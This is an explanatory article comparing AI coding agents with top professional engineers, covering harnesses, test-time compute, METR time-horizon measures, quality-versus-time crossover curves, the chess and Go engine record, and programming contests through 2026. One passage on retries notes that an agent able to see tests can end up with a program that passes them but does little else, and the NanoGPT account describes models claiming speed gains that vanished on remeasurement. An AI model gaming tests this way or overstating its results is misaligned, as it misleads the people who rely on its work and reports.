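# AI coding systems compared with top professional software engineers

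## What has to be fixed before an AI system and an engineer can be compared

Software engineers build computer programs and keep them working. Since the early 2020s, AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold systems that do part of this work. The first ones suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. By 2026, a user can describe a change in plain English and get back a finished edit to a large program. These systems are built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.

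Published comparisons of AI coding systems with the best human engineers reach conclusions ranging from "better than nearly everyone" to "not yet able to do the job". Many of these conclusions are compatible because the comparisons used different people, time limits, tasks and judges.

### From an instruction to a finished change

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until it marks the task as done. The programmer Simon Willison shortens this to "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and treats running code as the defining ability. Without running its code, a model cannot check whether the code works.

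ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the bug in the auth module", the part of a program that handles log-ins. Software around the model sends it this instruction and a list of tools it may call. The model requests a file, and the software opens it and adds its text to the model's input. After a few more files, the model requests a run of the project's existing tests. The software runs them and adds the result, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", to the input. The model then edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a problem found by the linter (a tool that flags careless code), and runs the tests once more. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting another tool, and the developer has a commit, a change recorded in the project's history.

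The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and sometimes repeated attempts. According to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, the harness manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Teaching slides from UT Austin place it between the model, which chooses the next step, and the operating system, which carries it out, so nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. In the slides' example, Claude Fable 5 is the model and Claude Code is the harness. OpenAI uses the name Codex for a family of products, and its *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness they share. A score for "Claude" or "Codex" therefore measures a model and a harness together.

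Swapping one ordinary harness for another may change a model's score little, but a harness that gives the model more attempts can change it a lot. Tristan Hume, who leads performance work at Anthropic, designed a test for job applicants there in which they speed up a program on a simulated chip. The score is the number of clock cycles the program needs, so lower is better. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reached 1,790 cycles in a casual Claude Code session and 1,579 after two hours in a harness built to use more computing power. By contrast, a commenter under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* recalls that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried Codex and Claude Code in place of its own harnesses and found no significant difference.

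Hume's harness gave the model more test-time compute, the computing power used while a model works on a problem rather than during training. It can go into longer reasoning, a longer loop, or many separate attempts. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure ability, cites the old and rather extreme case of AlphaCode, a contest-programming system from 2022. AlphaCode solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million.

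Retries help only if there is a way to pick out a good attempt. The same review cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, which found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, the common methods of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Retries therefore give AI systems a particular advantage on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly with tests or a score. If an agent can see the tests and retry enough times, it can end up with a program that passes them but does little else. Careful comparisons therefore use hidden tests, which are automatic checks that neither the engineer nor the AI system can see while writing the program.

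### The people, the budget, the task and the judge

"Human level" in software could mean the level of a programming contest finalist, a job applicant, a baseliner (a skilled person paid to do a benchmark task so that researchers can record how long it takes), or a maintainer (someone who is responsible for a codebase and decides which changes go in). These people differ in talent and in what they already know. A maintainer may have worked on the code for years, while a baseliner has usually never seen it before.

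METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length based on how long human "baseliners" take. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein explains that METR looks for people with reasonable expertise who would do such tasks at work, and averages the times of those who succeed. That average excludes the many failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis on a web forum, reports that the curve METR fitted to its human data implies 22% success on 16-hour tasks. METR has played these failures down because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The forum analysis extrapolated from models up to late 2025 and projected that AI would overtake the baseliners at every task length in September 2026. When it instead assumed hypothetical engineers who succeed on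 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date moved to April 2027. The extrapolation is fragile, but it shows how much a date for "human level" can depend on which humans are used for the comparison.

Changing the budget, in time or money, can by itself change whether the AI system or the engineer does better. In Hume's test, with two hours each, Claude Opus 4.5 in the better harness beat the best score any applicant had reached in that time. With no time limit, the fastest human solution was well ahead of anything Claude had produced, even with extensive test-time compute. The program, the simulated chip and the scoring were the same both times. An employer who looked only at the two-hour result would conclude that applicants had nothing left to offer. Hume, who had both results, published the test as an open challenge and invited anyone who could beat the model to apply.

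The task has to be fixed because writing code is only one part of a software engineer's job. An engineer also has to understand a system that other people wrote, decide how a new part should fit into it, and work out why it fails on some machines and not on others. Engineers also review colleagues' changes and maintain a program for as long as anyone uses it. Hume says that performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, but that their work now looks more like hard debugging, systems design, finding ways to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He adds that this work is difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

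Rein gives ease of checking as one reason why METR's tasks come mostly from software and neighbouring fields. The others are that METR's main worries about AI involve these skills and that AI developers concentrate on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the result a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. The bias seems real and mostly favours AI systems, since retries and automated training work best on the tasks that are easiest to score.

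Work can be judged by running time, hidden tests, an expert reader or a maintainer. In another note from July, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made progress according to their own running logs, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. The two models had been responding to random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' contributions met the maintainer's standard for merging into the shared code.

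Some work cannot be measured by the time it takes. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own staff grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

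### Quality against time

A single score at a single time limit leaves out most of what an employer would want to know. A fuller comparison needs two curves, one for the human and one for the AI, showing the quality of the result at each amount of time spent. METR writes these as s_H(x) and s_A(x), where s is the score and x is what each side uses, in hours, dollars or tokens (the small chunks of text in which AI companies meter their models).

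In an invented example, an engineer and an agent both try to speed up the same program, and their results are scored automatically from 0 to 100. The engineer spends the first hour reading the code and then gains 4 points per hour. The agent has 40 points after its first hour and gains 5 more each time its working time doubles. After t hours, for t ≥ 1, the engineer has 4(t − 1) points and the agent has 40 + 5 log₂ t.

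| Hours for each side (invented figures) | Agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 4 |
| 8 | 55 | 28 |
| 16 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 62 | 76 |

The agent is far ahead at 2 hours, but the engineer is comfortably ahead at 20. Their curves meet at 16 hours. This is the crossover time, the time limit above which the human's result is better than the AI's on the same task. If the engineer gained 8 points an hour instead, the crossover would fall to just under 8 hours. With the original engineer, giving the agent 10 extra points at every time limit, a large improvement by most standards, would raise the crossover only to about 19 hours. The faster the engineer's score rises, the less a fixed gain in the agent's score delays the crossover.

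The shapes are invented, but they have some basis in evidence. Hume found that people typically spend half of a two-hour test reading and understanding the problem before they optimise anything. Many studies of test-time compute report roughly logarithmic gains, where each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement. METR describes agents as ahead of people on small budgets and behind on large ones for most tasks in mid-2026, but warns that this could change. Similarly, how well a person does against a machine at chess differs between blitz and classical games because the thinking time differs.

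METR calls the same crossing point, measured in money, the "expenditure horizon". If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either moves the crossing a long way. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross, and the useful figure is the ratio of costs for the same result. The curves also depend on what each side knows in advance, since someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. METR recommends telling both sides their budget and the scoring rule beforehand, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

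### Which clock, and whether the human works alone

"Twenty hours" can mean elapsed time, human working hours, or a stand-in for cost. Apart from sleep, these stay roughly proportional for one engineer, but not for an agent, because a company can run many copies of it at once.

Suppose the invented engineer costs $150 an hour, the rate METR used for NanoGPT contributors, and the agent costs $10 an hour, a made-up figure. Twenty hours of the engineer's time costs $3,000, which buys 300 hours of the agent's. By the formula above, the agent then scores 81 and the engineer 76, although the engineer scored higher when both had the same number of hours. Fifteen copies of the agent running in parallel could finish within the same 20 hours, provided that fifteen short runs are worth as much as one long one.

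METR asks why an agent that beats a human for $1,000 can't be run twice for twice the gain. It answers with a model of apple-picking, in which agents can reach only certain kinds of improvement. A second run then finds little that the first missed, while the human can still make other improvements. A comparison also has to include spending on experiments. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, between 70% and 90% of the money went on computers for experiments, partly because the harness was wasteful. Comparing only wages with token prices would have missed nearly all of that spending.

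Finally, a comparison has to specify whether the human has AI help. Published results do not always distinguish between an AI working alone, a human working alone and a human using AI. The applicant whose two-hour score Claude Opus 4.5 matched had made heavy use of an earlier Claude. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used baseliners who had eight hours to get the best score they could on research-engineering problems. They also had access to AI tools, which the paper acknowledges may have raised their scores. Because the people in both cases could use AI, the AI systems probably performed better relative to unaided people than these scores indicate.

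METR points to evidence from 2025 of people doing worse with AI than without it, though it expects people who use the tools efficiently to do at least as well as either the human or the AI alone. A person can always ignore the AI or hand it the whole task. A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour level of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours of active time, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, this figure compares the newer assistant with the older one and doesn't show how an engineer with no assistant would have done.

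## Chess and Go engines at fast and slow time controls

Computers beat the best chess players at fast games years before they beat them at slow ones. If programming follows the same pattern, AI systems should beat top engineers at tasks lasting an hour or two before they do so at tasks lasting weeks. But the delay in chess was about three to twelve years, depending on what counts as a win, and Go doesn't clearly follow the pattern.

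A chess engine chooses a move by looking ahead through continuations and estimating which side is better at the end of each. The time control is the thinking time each player gets. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), blitz games typically allow 3 to 5 minutes per player, rapid games 10 to 25 minutes, and classical games an hour or more. In correspondence chess, players can spend days on one move. Elo points measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

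### The chess record

| Date | Engine and opponent | Time control | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fritz 2, Garry Kasparov | Blitz | Lost 4½–6½ |
| May 1994 | Fritz 3, 17 grandmasters | Blitz | Shared first, lost play-off |
| Late summer 1994 | Chess Genius, Kasparov | Rapid | Won |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | Classical | Lost 2–4 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | Classical | Won 3½–2½ |
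| October 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | Classical | Drew 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | Classical | Drew 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz, Kasparov | Classical | Drew 2–2 |
| 2004–05 | Hydra, Arno Nickel | Correspondence | Lost 0–2 |
| June 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | Classical | Won 5½–½ |
| Nov–Dec 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | Classical | Won 4–2 |

Fritz 3 ran on a Pentium PC at the 1994 blitz tournament in Munich. ChessBase, Fritz's publisher, lists nine grandmasters who lost to it, including Kasparov, then world champion, and puts its performance above 2800 Elo. Fritz and Kasparov shared first place, and Kasparov won the play-off. The Independent's *Chess* column gave the play-off score as 4–1 at the time, but Young (2004), in a list of early computer results, gives Kasparov four wins and two draws. Less than four months later, Chess Genius knocked Kasparov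 out of a tournament of 25-minute games in London.

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, won its first classical game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997. The rematch was controversial because IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games and adjust the program between rounds, while Kasparov had none of Deep Blue's recent games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning one match didn't make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. In its account, engines overtook the best human players in 2006, when the engine Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

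Engines first won a single game against the world champion at blitz in 1992, at rapid in 1994 and at classical in 1996, with about two years between each step. Deep Blue won its match three years after Fritz shared first place in Munich, but Fritz ran on a PC, while Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose processors and examined 200 million positions a second. Engines on commercially available computers drew matches with the champions in 2002 and 2003 and first won one in 2006. The first draw came about eight years after Munich, and the first win about twelve and a half years after.

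The run of draws misled people. In *Chess* (2006), the programmer Jeff Atwood quoted the statistician Jeff Sonas, who saw no sign that the world's top 200 players were losing ground to computers. Atwood agreed, and thought further gains in hardware and algorithms were unlikely to matter much. That December, Kramnik lost a match to Deep Fritz in which he overlooked a checkmate in one move. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions was in 2005.

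Humans could beat engines at correspondence chess for much longer, but its rules allow players to use engines, so Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, had engines of his own when he beat Hydra 2–0 over six months. In ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), he said that extra thinking time had not improved Hydra's play in most of the critical positions, and that once it chose a wrong plan in a quiet position, deeper calculation didn't correct it. Nickel thought that Adams might hold a faster version of Hydra to a draw at classical speed, but Adams scored only half a point in six games.

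Hydra also failed to reach the quarter-finals of a tournament in which grandmasters could consult engines, with an hour per player plus 15 seconds a move. Nickel guessed that it would have done better at 15 minutes. People could still improve on an engine's play for years after that. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he could still win by out-researching his opponents until neural-network engines arrived around 2021. In one game he prepared a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win. By this account, human help stopped adding much about fifteen years after Kramnik's defeat.

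### What each side gains from extra time

The number of positions an engine must consider grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that if each player has 10 possible moves, an engine must consider 10⁴ = 10,000 positions to see four moves ahead and 10⁶, a million, to see six. The depth an engine reaches therefore grows with the logarithm of its thinking time. If each extra move of depth adds about the same strength, each doubling of time should add a fixed number of rating points. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses the same reasoning to explain why exponentially faster computers produced only linear gains in chess ratings.

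Thompson and colleagues found that, across programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. That is about 73 points per doubling, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 60%. The Deep Blue team had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

The figure of 73 probably overstates how much one engine gains from more time, since the later programs also had better software. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which ran old and new versions of the engine Stockfish against each other, attributes only 30–50% of progress to computing power. The gain per doubling also shrinks as an engine gets more time.

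The human gain is harder to measure, but a 1998 match gives a crude estimate. The engine Rebel 10 played Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, at three speeds. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½, but lost the two classical games ½–1½. A 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points and a 25% score to an equal deficit, so Anand gained about 380 points more than Rebel did from the slower clock. This estimate rests on only two classical games, and it would be half as large if Anand had drawn the one he won.

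It makes sense that longer games help people more than engines. Five minutes for 40 moves leaves 7.5 seconds per move, which is hardly enough for a person to check a promising idea for mistakes. The Independent reported that Kramnik lost a piece to Fritz within 11 moves in Munich. An engine can still check short tactical sequences at that speed. With two hours for 40 moves, a player has three minutes per move and can remove the worst errors before making longer plans. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* reports that players short of time do especially badly on complex decisions and tend to choose safer moves, while longer games let them create and manage more complicated positions. People also examine only a few promising lines, so they waste less of the extra time on bad moves than engines do.

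These results suggest that the delay between fast and slow games is roughly the human's extra gain from the slower clock divided by the engines' yearly improvement. Thompson and colleagues put that improvement at 37.6 points a year, so a gain of 380 points implies a delay of about ten years, which is between the eight years to a drawn match and the twelve and a half to a win. The close fit is partly luck, because the 380 comes from so few games, but the rule also helps explain Go.

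### Go

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. It played the European champion, Fan Hui, in London in October 2015. On each of five days they played a formal game, with one hour per player followed by three 30-second overtime periods, and an informal game with only the overtime periods. Silver and colleagues (2016), who developed AlphaGo, report that it won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

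A Go player in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* concluded that AlphaGo struggled a bit when time was tight, the reverse of the chess pattern. More computing power did help AlphaGo. A version running on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points. But Fan thought longer time limits would have helped him, according to the referee, Toby Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. AlphaGo's quick moves also gave Fan less time to think during its turns.

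Ten games can't settle which of them was right. If the clock made no difference and AlphaGo was going to lose two of the ten anyway, there would be a 22% chance that both losses fell in the five informal games (10 of the 45 possible pairs). Fan may also have been experimenting in the informal games, since they didn't count towards the match result and two of the formal games reused openings from the afternoons.

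The result is too weak to show that engines surpassed professionals at slow Go before fast Go, but it doesn't support the claim that engines always surpass humans at fast play first. The size of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs probably matters more. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against them, a lead of roughly 1,000 rating points. An improvement that large could let an engine overtake a professional at every ordinary time control at once, even if the human gained several hundred points from a slower clock.

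### From games to programming

Erdil (2024), *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. One commenter objected that whenever AI could do a task at all, it did it far faster than people. Erdil replied that in 1997, chess engines on home computers could match the top players only with orders of magnitude more thinking time than the humans had. Another participant responded that giving both sides more time favored the humans, because their way of searching scaled better. On this view, the two performance curves cross at most once, so a side that falls behind at long time limits stays behind at longer ones.

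The two positions are compatible because Erdil held the human's time fixed and gave the engine more, while the reply gave both more time. The comparison at equal time matters more to an employer with a deadline.

In an online argument about competitive coding, one commenter said that dismissing contests as unlike real software work was like dismissing speed chess as unlike chess. The commenter granted that there were differences, but said it was the same game and still depended on understanding the problem. Another replied that real software was closer to armies on a battlefield, because a large application involves considerations that don't arise in a single-purpose program. They disagreed about whether short and long tasks use the same skill. They mostly do in chess, but that is a large assumption to make about software, especially when the long task includes finding out what to build.

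Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other professions and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under stress within a decade. Edwards argues that most professions have tools like those of correspondence players, and that once human effort stops mattering in correspondence chess, other fields will soon follow. This argument rests on analogy, with no measurements from the other fields.

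People also use chess to argue about jobs. A commenter on *Chess engines didn't replace Magnus Carlsen, and AI won't replace you* objected that audiences pay to watch human players even though engines are better, whereas a large company will pick the machine if it can. *Deep Blue*, an essay comparing chess with programming, similarly notes that most people only care whether software works. This point seems right, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers keep an advantage on longer tasks.

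### Where software differs from a game

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a result that a computer can determine from the board, so DeepMind could train part of AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games the program played against itself, each with a known winner. Most software has no single score, and METR (2025) suspects that this puts AI systems at a disadvantage. The comparison with chess should therefore work best for tasks such as making a program faster, and worst for designing one that other people have to maintain.

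Requirements also change during a software project, whereas the rules of chess stay fixed during a game. One commenter in the discussion about Carlsen argued that a person with AI would beat AI alone because of drifting specifications, integration and liability. But changing requirements could also help an agent, since it can rewrite code cheaply.

Parallel work probably favours AI systems more in software engineering than it did in chess. A chess engine can spread its search over many processors, but they all work on the same move, whereas coding agents can build different parts of a program at the same time.

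Engineers have an advantage over AI agents in learning on the job. Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of Deep Fritz before the 2002 match, and won two games by steering into positions it handled badly. Engineers can similarly learn about a codebase and its users, and will still remember what they learned a month later. An agent keeps such lessons only if its harness stores them or its developer trains them into a later model.

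Programmers can also run tests and fix their mistakes, whereas a chess player can't take back a move. Short time limits probably hurt engineers less by causing blunders than by leaving them little time to read unfamiliar code, as in Hume's test.

### What the comparison predicts for coding

If coding follows chess, the evidence should show the following.

1. On the same task, AI systems overtake top engineers at short time limits first, and the crossover time gets longer with newer systems. Hume's hiring test, where Claude led at two hours but not with unlimited time, fits this. A system that lost over two hours and won over two weeks would count against it.

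2. Where engineers still lead on long tasks, doubling the time for both sides helps the engineer more. If the agent gains as much from each doubling, the engineer's lead must come from something other than thinking time.

3. The delay between short and long tasks depends on how fast AI systems improve. Engines gained about 38 Elo points a year and took roughly a decade. Coding systems that improve several times faster, relative to the engineer's advantage on long tasks, would need only a few years or less, and a jump like AlphaGo's could make the delay too short to notice.

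4. More time doesn't rescue an agent that has misunderstood the problem, just as it didn't rescue Hydra. On such tasks its results should level off early, until a model with better judgement replaces it.

5. Engineers who use AI stay ahead of AI alone for some time after AI alone has passed unaided engineers, and they stay ahead longest on slow work. In chess this took about fifteen years to disappear.

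## Programming contests with a fixed time limit

In a programming contest, everyone gets the same problems and the same number of hours, and a computer scores the results. In July 2025, a human narrowly beat OpenAI's model in a ten-hour contest. A year later, an OpenAI system beat all the finalists over two days, and beat them again the next day on a different kind of problem.

### Exact problems and heuristic problems

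An algorithmic contest sets problems with exact answers. A program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on every hidden test, within limits on running time and memory. Contestants typically have about three hours for five to ten problems (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). For each problem, contestants read several paragraphs of description, find an algorithm fast enough for the largest inputs, and write it without mistakes. The website Codeforces holds such contests every week. School students compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and teams of university students in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The IOI also gives points for solving easier versions of a problem, called subtasks.

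A heuristic contest sets a problem for which nobody knows a practical way to find the best answer, and ranks programs by how good their answers are. In one contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder, each program had two seconds to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan a short route past all the pick-ups and drop-offs. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of combinations at roughly 10²⁰⁰. AtCoder's regular heuristic contests last either about four hours or one to two weeks, and contestants can keep submitting better programs until the end.

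Both types suit AI systems. The problem statement specifies everything the program has to do, so contestants don't need to ask a customer about requirements. They start from an empty file and don't need to understand anyone else's code. Feedback takes seconds, because the statement includes example inputs and outputs. In heuristic contests, AtCoder also supplies a tool that generates more inputs, so an agent can score its program on as many new cases as it needs. Old contests also make good training material. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the chipmaker Nvidia that was trained using 22,000 past problems.

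### Writing many programs and choosing a few

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode introduced an approach that later systems followed. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++, and ran them on the examples in the problem statement. About 99% failed, but tens of thousands could remain. A second model then wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. Programs in large groups are more likely to be correct because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways.

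Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021. On average, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated Codeforces rating, which works much like an Elo rating in chess, was 1238.

The next big gains came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models on simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was rated 808. The reasoning model o1 reached 1673, and an early version of its successor, o3, reached 2724, higher than 99.8% of competitors.

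Ratings vary widely even within the top 0.2%. Kevin114514, who won a Codeforces contest in November 2026, had a rating of 3659 beforehand. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 900 points below an opponent will finish ahead in fewer than one contest in a hundred.

OpenAI also entered a specialised version of o1 in the 2024 IOI. It generated 10,000 programs for each subtask and chose 50 per problem to submit, the same limit that applied to human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so it had generated better programs than the ones it chose.

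On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 with 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. El-Kishky and colleagues submitted the 50 programs, out of 1,024, on which o3 had used the most computing power. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

### The contests of 2025

| Date | Contest | Time limit | Best AI result | Best human result |
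|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | 10 hours | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | 5 hours | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| December 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 4 hours | 1st | 2nd |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | 2 days | 1st | 2nd |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, algorithmic | 7 hours | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
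| August 2026 | IOI | 10 hours over 2 days | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 of 600 |

About a dozen of the world's best contestants compete in Japan each year at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. In the 2025 heuristic final, they and an OpenAI model had ten hours to work on one optimisation problem. Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* reports that the problem was NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best answer quickly for large inputs, and that everyone used identical hardware.

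The model led for most of the contest. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again. Near the end, it was overtaken by Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions. He wrote afterwards that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)".

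The late change of lead fits the crossing curves described earlier, because Dębiak's score was still rising after the model's gains had slowed. On this problem, the crossover time was a little under ten hours for him and more than ten hours for the other finalists, none of whom caught the model. Particle.news reports that Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought the model excelled at raw optimisation but lagged in creative heuristics.

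Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) had found signs of the same weakness a month earlier in *ALE-Bench*, using 40 old AtCoder heuristic contests. On their scale, where the average human scored 1260, o3 scored 1116 on the four-hour contests and 946 on the longer ones. The models could not refine a working program in this test, so the extra contest time raised the human standard without helping the models. Among the twelve models in the main comparison, the seven strongest all did better on short contests. The five weakest did slightly better on long ones, perhaps because they were too far behind for the extra human effort to matter.

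At the ICPC World Finals in Baku that September, 139 teams of three students each had five hours and one computer to solve 12 problems. CPHOF, an archive of contest results, lists St. Petersburg State University as the winner with 11 problems solved. OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the system received the problems in the same PDF format as the students, had the same five hours and submitted its programs to an official judge.

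GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote programs, and the unreleased model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the unreleased model solved the last one on the ninth submission. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's total for each wrong submission on a problem it later solves, so the eight failures would have added 160 minutes. This penalty wouldn't have changed the result, because the ranking depends first on the number of problems solved.

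Google entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think remotely in the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, starting ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in 45 minutes and ten in total, which would have placed it second among the teams. Within half an hour it had solved Problem C, which no student team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025) add in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the organisers confirmed Google's solutions but did not examine the model or how Google ran it.

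Sakana's ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, the first known AI win in a major heuristic contest. The agent and 804 people had four hours to write a program that decided when to upgrade machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then went straight into first place. It exchanged the lead with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours into the contest.

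Sakana AI reports that the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an average of about 20 calls a minute over the four hours. It wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked, and used the summaries in the next batch. For an earlier contest, Sakana estimated that a person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while its agent could revise one about 100 times.

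ALE-Agent's winning program first built a plan greedily, taking whatever looked best at each step. It then used simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Annealing usually makes small changes, but this program also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. He hadn't anticipated the agent's annealing method, but thought humans had still done better on the greedy part.

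The win was ALE-Agent's first, and its rating across contests would have placed it 66th among active AtCoder users. Earlier in 2025, it had struggled in two-week contests and on problems where simulated annealing was a poor fit.

### The 2026 finals and after

In July 2026, AtCoder extended its heuristic final from one day to two and chose a problem designed to help humans, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak says in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) that the system "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that the exact number was hard to predict.

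His caution is reasonable, because a gap in heuristic scores doesn't convert reliably into working time. A contestant could close it in an afternoon with one good idea, or might never close it with the wrong approach. His estimate also gives people extra days while holding the AI's score where it was after two days. If the AI had kept improving too, the crossover time would be longer than he guessed. Between the two years, the crossover time seems to have risen from under ten hours to several days, a much faster change than in chess, though the comparison is rough because the problems and systems differed.

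The algorithmic final took place the next day. OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to compete in that division in 2025, but this time its system solved all five problems in the seven-hour contest, including two, C and E, that none of the 12 finalists solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, the system solved A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had tried D and E several times without success. No human had solved more than one problem by then. The system solved D after about three hours and E later.

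Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the team had never come across AtCoder problems nearly as hard as D and E. In tests on older contests, the system had usually finished all the problems within an hour. Dębiak observed that the AI was no longer helpless when it didn't find a solution quickly. The extra hours allowed it to solve five problems instead of three. Extra time helped the Hydra chess engine less when it had chosen a wrong plan.

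According to Minaiev, the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was releasing that week, with a small harness to increase test-time compute. It had no internet access. He thought OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

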